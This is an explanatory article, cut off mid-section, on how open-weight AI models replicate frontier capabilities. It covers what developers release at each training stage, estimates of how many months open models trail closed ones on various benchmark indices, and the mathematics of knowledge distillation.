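# Open replication of frontier AI capabilities: how it works and how much it adds

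## What gets released and what it means to reproduce a capability

In open replication, outsiders rebuild what a leading AI model can do, using materials that a developer has published. The models involved are mostly large language models, which take in and produce text and can now also write software and operate computers. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Nearly all of them are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some open-weight models are frontier-adjacent, meaning they perform at a level that the best closed models reached within roughly the past year.

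Publishing a model is hard to undo because a company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can quickly change or withdraw a service. So it matters how much a particular release adds to what others could have done anyway. That is harder to measure than how far open models trail closed ones.

### Training stages and what a developer can release

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. According to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for its largest open model, the first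 15 trillion chosen for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Pretraining takes most of the computing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining and its follow-up phases took 47 of those days.

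A developer can publish any of the following from this stage: the base weights, snapshots of the weights from earlier in the run, the training text, the code that filtered the text, and the code that ran the training. It can also publish only a description, or nothing. Developers most often hold back the text, according to *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a checklist of the parts of a model that a developer might release. Some of the reasons are legal. Much of the text belongs to other people, and even a developer with the right to train on it may not have the right to share it.

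All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects tasks with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. This works the same way as pretraining but uses far less text. The thing to release at this stage is the set of examples, which another team can use to train a different base model. Many of the answers now come from stronger models, a practice known as distillation.

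The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer rates its attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that checks the final answer or runs the code. For tasks that are harder to check, it is often a second model. This stage has no complete file of right answers to release, so a developer who wants others to be able to repeat it has to publish the problems, the scoring rules or judge model, the environments (simulated settings in which the model acts), and the training code.

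Developers add their own steps. Between the two stages, Ai2 trained its model on pairs of better and worse answers. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them back into one.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a version of Nemotron for olympiad mathematics, is an example of near-complete openness about post-training. NVIDIA published the fine-tuning examples, the problem set and training recipe for reinforcement learning, the weights after each of the two stages, the code for running the model, and the proofs it submitted to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

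A written method alone may not be enough to reproduce a model. *The Model Openness Framework* accepts a technical report that lacks the detail needed to do so. Ettinger and colleagues also found the theory of post-training so undeveloped that they had to find the right settings for their base model by experiment, and anyone who applies their recipe to a different base model will probably need to experiment again.

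### From API-only to fully open

Each part of a model can be released or withheld, so "open or closed" is a poor description. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: closed to everyone outside the company, staged release, hosted access, programmatic access, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the two-way split a false dichotomy and adds that the risks and benefits of a release depend on exactly which parts it includes.

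Claude and the main GPT models are near the closed end. Their developers keep the weights, and customers send requests and get answers through an API, an interface for other programs.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). The weights were released on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Few people own hardware that could run the model, and seven hosting companies were soon selling access to it. Under the licence, any hosting business with revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure code with the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*,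 2026). The model card offers no training data, so outsiders can run K3, study it and train it further, but they cannot recreate it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron family is partly open. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the weights, the software, the recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which is most but not all of the data. Even an incomplete data release can be useful to others. NVIDIA's published datasets supply more than a fifth of the tokens in the pretraining mix listed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

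Ai2's OLMo models are fully open. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix, the larger pool it drew the mix from, the data for every later stage, the code, the intermediate snapshots and the training logs.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Code and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, main GPT models | No | No | No training code |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | None on the model card | Technical report, some infrastructure code |
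| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes, including the base model | Most | Recipes, software, reinforcement-learning environments |
| Olmo 3 | Yes, including intermediate snapshots | All | All, with logs |

Olmo 3 is the most complete release in this table, but it is also by far the smallest open model. K3 has nearly ninety times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3. Outsiders therefore can't yet rerun the recipe for a frontier model from start to finish. Ai2 has been working on the engineering side of this problem, and in October 2026 it announced Olmo-core 3, open training code for large models that, like K3, use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

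The terms for open models are not settled. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models released with their data and code, and classifies DeepSeek's models as open weights. O'Grady (2026), in *Open and Closed*, calls a model "fully open" if it has a recognised open-source licence, whether or not its data is released, so DeepSeek's models qualify. Comparisons between "open" and "closed" models can change considerably depending on which definition the author uses.

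### What "reproduce" can mean

In the strictest sense, reproducing a capability means rerunning the training with the same data and code and getting roughly the same model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents a release meant to allow this, and describes the code, datasets, snapshots and logs as those "required to reproduce and expand on the models". Solaiman holds that nobody can replicate a model without its entire original training data. By that standard, only Moonshot could reproduce K3 and, strictly speaking, only NVIDIA could reproduce Nemotron.

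Much more often, people mean that an open model has matched a closed one's score on some benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), by whatever method. Most comparisons rest on this because it is easy to check. O'Grady, who relies on benchmarks himself as the least bad measure available, lists their problems: test questions leak into training data, developers mostly report their own scores, and nobody has standardised the test conditions. The footnotes to Moonshot's table illustrate the last problem. On one long programming test, K3 scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 had hit a "fallback" on 35% of the tasks instead of running normally, and Moonshot concedes that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

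For users, and probably for anyone worried about misuse, the most important sense of reproducing a capability is matching the closed model on tasks that neither developer prepared for. A project can match the closed model's score without achieving this, even if no one cheated.

Suppose a closed model solves 80% of the tasks in a public test of 500 software bugs, all from twelve well-known Python projects. An open project tries to match it but cannot see how the company trained it. The team writes 20,000 practice bugs for the same twelve projects, excluding the test's own bugs, and fine-tunes an open-weight model on them. Their model also reaches 80%, five months after the closed one. An insurance company then gives both models 50 bugs from its billing system, an old program that neither developer has seen, written in another language. The closed model fixes 30 and the open one fixes 12. The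 practice bugs taught the open model how the twelve projects are structured and where their bugs tend to occur, and little of that helps with the billing system.

In an experiment on a Nemotron-family base model, NVIDIA generated questions modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks, but not the test portions, and added them to the last phase of pretraining. The model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average mathematics score hardly changed. NVIDIA wanted the model to learn skills that transfer between tasks, and some of the gain may well reflect such skills, but the score alone can't show how much came from practice with the question format.

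Results on less familiar tests sometimes look quite different. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model roughly ties with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size on HumanEval, a widely used coding test (65.8 to 65.6), but loses by 21.8 to 40.3 on a coding test that the Olmo team had not run before release. This is weak evidence, since Qwen also leads on several of the familiar coding tests. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* claims more generally that newer benchmarks keep showing a wider practical gap between Chinese open models and the best Western ones than the older benchmarks do. That is a journalist's interpretation rather than a measurement, but it fits with every vendor optimising for the older benchmarks, as the article says they do. The natural remedy is to test on new problems, and NVIDIA had 200 olympiad problems written for its mathematics model. It then published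 them, so later models could be trained on them.

### Lag and uplift

Lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level and an open model reaching it. If the closed model gets there at time *t*<sub>closed</sub> and the open one at time *t*<sub>open</sub>, then

lag = *t*<sub>open</sub> − *t*<sub>closed</sub>.

A capability level is meaningful only on a particular test, so each test has its own lag. By O'Grady's count, open models took three months to match Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA and one month on a set of software bugs. In the hypothetical example above, the lag is five months on the public test and has not yet ended on the billing system.

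Uplift is what a release adds:

uplift = outcome with the release − outcome without it.

The outcome can be a date. If open models reach some level in month 8 and would otherwise have reached it in month 14, the release brought that level forward by six months. The outcome can also be money or computing. A team that starts from somebody else's base model skips the stage that took 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days. Or it can be the score that a given team reaches on a given budget. NVIDIA measured something close to this when it added a set of legal texts and questions, since published, to the training of a smaller Nemotron model, and the average on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7. That experiment shows what the data did for NVIDIA's model, but not whether an outsider without the release would have put together something similar.

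The outcome can also be access to harmful tasks, meaning the number of dangerous tasks a person can get working help with that they couldn't have got otherwise. This number can't be converted into the other units. Solaiman notes that people who can download a model can more easily remove its safety controls. A release might therefore add nothing to the best available score but still add a lot of access to harmful tasks, if equally capable closed models would have refused to help.

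A short lag between a closed model and an open one that matches it doesn't show how much open releases contributed. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of capability in January, and an open model built on weights that company A published in March reaches the same level in June. The lag is five months. If company B published nearly equal weights in April, the builders would have used those in the absence of A's and finished in July, so A's release saved them one month. If nothing comparable was available, they would have had to pretrain their own model and finished the following March, so A's release saved them nine months. Lag depends only on what happened, whereas measuring uplift also requires the date the open model would have arrived without the release, which nobody can observe.

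The second date is sometimes easy to guess and sometimes practically impossible. Lambert's timeline of open models lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people who rely on open models would have waited about another month for the next strong release. How much that delay would have mattered depends on the work. In Moonshot's own table, K3 beats GLM-5.2 by 67.5 to 46.2 on one programming test but only by 93.5 to 91.2 on GPQA. GLM-5.3 came out so soon after K3 that it is unlikely to owe much to K3's weights. It is much harder to estimate when a model released a year later would have appeared without K3, because its developers would have had all that time to study K3 and train on its answers.

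## How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates of the lag in general ability range from about six weeks to ten months. They mostly cover the same models, and often use the same scores, so much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some are based on how long open models take to reach a given score on a given test. Others come from placing every model on a single scale of ability and comparing the best open and closed models on it.

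### Timing each score

In the timing method, an analyst picks a benchmark and a score, say 60%, and measures the time from when the first closed model reaches that score to when the first open model does. Repeating this for other scores and benchmarks produces a collection of waiting times.

The usual example is OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It was the first model to pass certain scores on several benchmarks. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1's weights 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same scores.

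The broadest comparison of this kind, from 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and yields about 110 usable measurements of how long open models took to match closed ones. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret.

The main practical difficulty is that few benchmarks have results for every model. If nobody tested the open model that would have reached 60% first, the measured lag is too long. The analysts had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether a missing model would probably have changed each measured lag. They discarded the doubtful cases, then restored some where they thought Claude had been too strict. They didn't correct for another bias, which makes the lag look somewhat longer than it is. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run,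 and closed models get more chances at one because most testers try more closed models than open ones.

### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark can't distinguish among weak models, which all score near zero, or among the strong models released a year or two later, which all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

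The index borrows a statistical model from the theory of exams, called item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind it. Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

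score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 158 should score about 83%, and a model at 142 about 17%. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to match the recorded scores as closely as possible. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B help put them on the same scale.

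The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores fix the scale for all other models. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points matched roughly one doubling of the "time horizon", which the testing organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relation still holds, a model eight points ahead has a time horizon about three times as long.

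Epoch AI first used the index to measure the lag in October 2025. It measured how long the open frontier took to reach each level of capability after the closed frontier did, starting from January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded to three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 points. The lag varied widely. It vanished in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned when OpenAI's o1 models came out. Epoch's 2024 estimate of about a year is now mainly of historical interest. It reflects the time open models took to match GPT-4, which Epoch later estimated at about 14 months for DeepSeek-V2.

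In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the estimate for that year alone and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model so far, found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better, and counted the days in between. The rise from three months to four does not show that open models fell further behind, because four is well inside the error range of the earlier estimate, and a 33-month average is a poor guide to any particular five months.

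### Why eight points is not four months

Epoch's two figures for early 2026 don't seem to fit together. The closed frontier has been rising by something like 15 points a year. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, fitted 14.3 points a year to OpenAI's models and 18.1 to Anthropic's, leaving out the latter's restricted Mythos Preview. At 15 points a year, 8 points should take

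8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months,

and not four. Epoch's own illustration makes the mismatch look worse. It compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. The gap in points is one score subtracted from another, but the gap in months allows for error in the scores. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore score lower and still count as having caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months, which is close to 6.4. The remaining difference could easily come from rounding, or from applying a single average pace to a frontier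 that moves in jumps.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule can matter. Its ECI was 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. On scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its score was uncertain, with a range from 148 to 159. If K2.6 came out ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models in more than one recalculation in twenty, but did not beat Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, that often, the rule would cut its lag to two and a half months without any change in the scores.

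The lenient rule avoids declaring a model behind when the data don't show a clear difference, but it always resolves that uncertainty in the open model's favor. Four months is therefore best read as about the shortest lag consistent with the scores, and six months is the better single guess.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the closed models that today's best open model can match. The forward-looking gap is how long it will take before anyone can download the equivalent of today's best closed model, and it has to be forecast. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 were the backward-looking gap in January 2025 and the forward-looking gap in September 2024, when nobody could have known the figure.

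The two gaps are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same pace. Suppose the closed frontier is *g* points ahead, and that closed models gain *a* points a year and open models *b*. Then

backward-looking gap = *g* / *a*, and forward-looking gap = *g* / *b*.

With *g* = 8 and *a* = 15, open models are now at the level closed models reached 6.4 months ago. If open models gain only 12 points a year, they need eight months to reach the level closed models have now.

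scaling01 attempted the forecast in July 2026, using Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic had launched it on 7 April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The trend for Chinese models as a group reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, and the trend for Moonshot alone reached it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months. Looking back, by contrast, scaling01 put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

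The forecast may have been too pessimistic. Mythos Preview was only about a point better than Claude Fable 5 by scaling01's figures. By early November, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores above Fable 5 on a different index. It's hard to be sure without an ECI score for K3.1 Pro.

Waits that haven't ended cause a subtler problem. In late 2026, the only finished waits that began in mid-2026 are short ones. If an analyst groups finished waits by the date of the closed model and averages them, the lag will therefore appear to shrink towards the present whether or not it has. The 17-benchmark comparison avoids this by grouping waits by the date of the open model that ended them.

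### The latest reading

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, from 3 December. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company builds the index with item response theory so that models released years apart can be compared on one scale, much as on the ECI. For each major open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score.

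The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days passed before Raschka measured the lag. Any lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Figures taken on release days therefore show each open model's lag at its smallest: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch's daily averages also include the time spent waiting for a better open model.

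Raschka's method also tends to give shorter lags than timing each score, even on identical data. Suppose closed models reach 60% on a test in January, 65% in March and 70% in May. Open models stay below 60% until August, when a new one scores 70%. Timing each score gives waits of seven, five and three months, an average of five. Looking back from the new model's score, as Raschka does, gives three. Both answers are correct, since people who rely on open models waited seven months for 60% and the new model is three months behind. In the 17-benchmark comparison, for example, Kimi K2.5 ended a ten-month wait in January 2026 but was itself less than ten months behind.

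### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open models now catch up with closed ones much faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose separate benchmarks for each, because they think a benchmark suits only the models of its time. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and score each model by its average across the era's benchmarks. They then measure how long open models take to pass the era's first leading closed model.

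In the early era that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 points. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, and no open model overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, which open models passed after 8.5 months. In the current agentic era, when models carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

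Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. GPT-5.2, released within three weeks of Opus 4.5, did better than it on the agentic benchmarks used in the comparison, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Measured that way, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also not typical of its era. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and by December DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched it, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

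The treatment of R1 matters more than any of this, since it can put the lag behind o1-preview at 4.3 months, 8.5 months, or more than 11. Raschka's figure for the reasoning era, 130 days (4.3 months), assumes that R1 caught up with OpenAI in January 2025. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12.1 points short and DeepSeek's revised version of 28 May closed the gap, so they put the lag at 8.5 months. On WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, neither version caught up with o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, written in 2025, found the gap still open 11 months after o1-preview.

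Whether the lag grew or shrank depends on that choice. If R1 counts, the lag grew slightly, from 4.3 months in the reasoning era to between 4.8 and six in the agentic one. If only the revision counts, it fell from 8.5 months to the same range, a drop of between 29% and 44%. R1 ends several of the waits in the 17-benchmark comparison, so that comparison has the lag at its shortest around January 2025 and growing since. Its public and private benchmarks both show this pattern, which is some reason to believe it. But R1 came unusually soon after a new kind of model, and the lags that follow an unusually short one will tend to be longer.

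In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, written in February, Lambert (2026) thinks the lag is holding steady at about six months and expects the best open models to stay six to nine months behind. He is a prominent advocate of open models, so he would not be inclined to exaggerate the lag. He is surprised that they have stayed so close, given how much more the leading American companies can spend.

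Straight-line forecasts of when open models will catch up have done badly so far. In June 2026 the AI hosting company Doubleword fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and extended it to zero. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) takes its title from the result, though not very seriously. When the company repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and wasn't falling. On 3 December, also the date of Raschka's reading, the best open model was three months behind. A roughly steady lag with large swings fits these results better than a steady decline or rise.

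| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Time to reach each score, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Time to reach each score, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
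| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on a preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo on the Progress Index | 177 days |

The lag in a single field can differ from all of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

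### One model, three lags

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the American frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, while Raschka had it 95 days behind on the Progress Index. On the ECI, which scaling01 calculated from the first few benchmark results, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Different release dates explain at most 11 days of these differences, since scaling01 counted from Moonshot's announcement on 16 July and Raschka from the release of the weights on 27 July.

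At the time, tests of agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI has no weights set by hand, and a model gains most on it by doing well on difficult tests. K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on one of those tests, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that are mostly secret. scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the measure of general ability, which seems fair. But K3's ECI score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May figures, the low end is about the level of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the high end is about the level of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, so the lag could be anything from about three months to seven.

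The tests in the Intelligence Index also change over time. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on 30 April, put the best open models 3 to 6 points behind the leading closed ones. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18. The closed models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also replaced some of the tests with ones on which Chinese models do worse, so the two gaps can't be directly compared. Raschka used the Progress Index for this reason.

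### Public and private tests

The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests, and it comes from one group of analysts, who used the same method for both. The obvious explanation is that open developers train towards the public tests. Cloutier and colleagues think this is easy to do with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Closed developers can do it too, but Epoch AI thinks open ones plausibly do it more aggressively, and gives this as a reason why its own four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Lambert thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit, and that the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter.

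Private tests have problems of their own, which may account for some of the extra four months or so. Most leading open models come from Chinese companies that also sell access to them. Using those services would reveal the secret questions to the developers, so careful testers run the models on other companies' servers, under agreements not to keep the data. These hosting companies sometimes set a model up slightly wrong, which makes it perform a little worse than it should and is hard to notice. Such errors lower only the open models' scores, and they affect private tests most. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

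Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the private ARC-AGI puzzles have been partly exposed through the services used to test closed models. If this exposure helped anyone, it helped closed developers, whose models would have reached each score sooner than they otherwise would have, making the lag of open models look longer than it is.

The two groups of tests also differ in content. All three benchmarks that the analysts class as "reasoning" are private, and reasoning is where open models trail most. Open models may do worse on those tests because the questions are secret or because the models are weaker at reasoning, and 17 benchmarks are too few to tell which. Researchers could test this more cleanly by writing one large set of questions, publishing a random half, and comparing the lag on the two halves a year later.

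Still, training towards public tests is probably a large part of the explanation, because it also fits what users report. Cloutier and colleagues say they still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on the tests they selected. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect stand-in for real work. If they are right, the lag on ordinary work could be longer than even the private tests suggest, because developers train on the kinds of problem that are easy to score, and private tests use those kinds too. Closed developers also have more business customers to learn from. But this is a guess, because nobody has measured the lag on real work.

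### Models that outsiders have not seen

Every estimate here counts from the day a closed model became available, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public didn't get Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, until June.

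Anyone interested in when developers were first able to build something, as opposed to when users could first get it, has to correct for this:

lag in building = lag in release + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

The building lag is the release lag plus the time the closed company held its model before release, minus the time the open developer held its own. If the closed company holds its model for four months and the open developer for one, a release lag of four months means a building lag of seven. If both hold their models for four months, the two lags are equal. scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing at American companies adds about a month. Cloutier and colleagues don't think longer testing explains why the release lag has fallen, because even on a generous assumption the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was 114 days, about half of GPT-4's. Open developers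 rarely say when they finished training, so correcting for holding times is mostly guesswork, though it very likely makes the lag longer.

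## Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer several months behind the leader can learn from a stronger model, an advantage the leader doesn't have. In distillation, the developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. How much the student gains depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer can get and on what the student could already do.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

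The method is called distillation, after *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to turn large networks into smaller, cheaper ones. A trained network gives every possible answer a probability, and the small probabilities on wrong answers contain a lot of information about how it generalises. In their example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained the small network to reproduce the whole set of probabilities.

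A network computes its probabilities from raw scores. If option *i* has the score *z*<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is" and gives 90% to Dodoma, 9% to Dar es Salaam and 1% to Nairobi (treating each name as one token). At a temperature of 2, these become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the unlikely options have more influence on the training. If *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, both at temperature *T*, training tries to reduce

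loss = −*T*² Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub> − *w* log *q*<sub>correct</sub>.

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The term with the small weight *w* uses a temperature of 1 and rewards the student for giving a high probability to the known right answer, if there is one. The factor *T*² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

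Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a small one made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The small network still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

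A language model generates one token at a time, so the same loss applies at every position in a text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls training with this loss soft distillation. In hard distillation, the student learns only from text the teacher produced.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Outsiders can usually only use hard distillation with a closed model. In February 2026 Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the original technique isn't possible with models behind an API, because they don't expose the necessary information. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation.

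Hard distillation is older than chatbots. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a small translation model to match a large one's probabilities for complete translations. There are far too many possible translations to list, so they had the large model translate each training sentence and trained the small model on the results. As *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) sets out, this replaces a sum over every possible output with a single term for the teacher's best one. With a chatbot, the developer sends it prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The loss is

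loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub>),

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer and *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the student gives it, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the same loss as in any other supervised fine-tuning.

In the Tanzania example, the saved text would most likely contain only "Dodoma". It wouldn't show the student whether the teacher was 90% or 51% sure, or that Dar es Salaam was the main alternative. About one answer in eleven would contain "Dar es Salaam", and training would push the student towards it as hard as towards the right answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that sampled text is still an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so with enough samples the student would learn the same probabilities. But in a long answer almost every position is unique and gets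 one sample, so hard distillation needs more data to teach the same thing.

Anyone can compute the probabilities that an open-weight teacher assigns to any text. This makes an open-weight model a better teacher than an equally capable closed one, and people can also build on it directly.

### Grading the student's own attempts

Another problem is that students learn to continue the teacher's text, but in use they have to continue their own. After an early mistake that the teacher would never make, a student is in a situation its training didn't cover, and its errors accumulate.

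On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. The student answers a prompt, and the developer runs the teacher over the answer to find the probability it would have given each token. This is cheap, since the teacher doesn't have to write anything. In the simplest version, each token gets the score

log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub>) − log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub>),

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student gives Dar es Salaam 60% and writes it, while the teacher gives it 9%, the score is log(0.09 / 0.60), or about −1.9. If the student gives Dodoma 35% and happens to write that, the score is log(0.90 / 0.35), or about +0.9.

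Averaged over what the student writes, this score is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = Σ *q* log(*q* / *p*), forward KL = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*).

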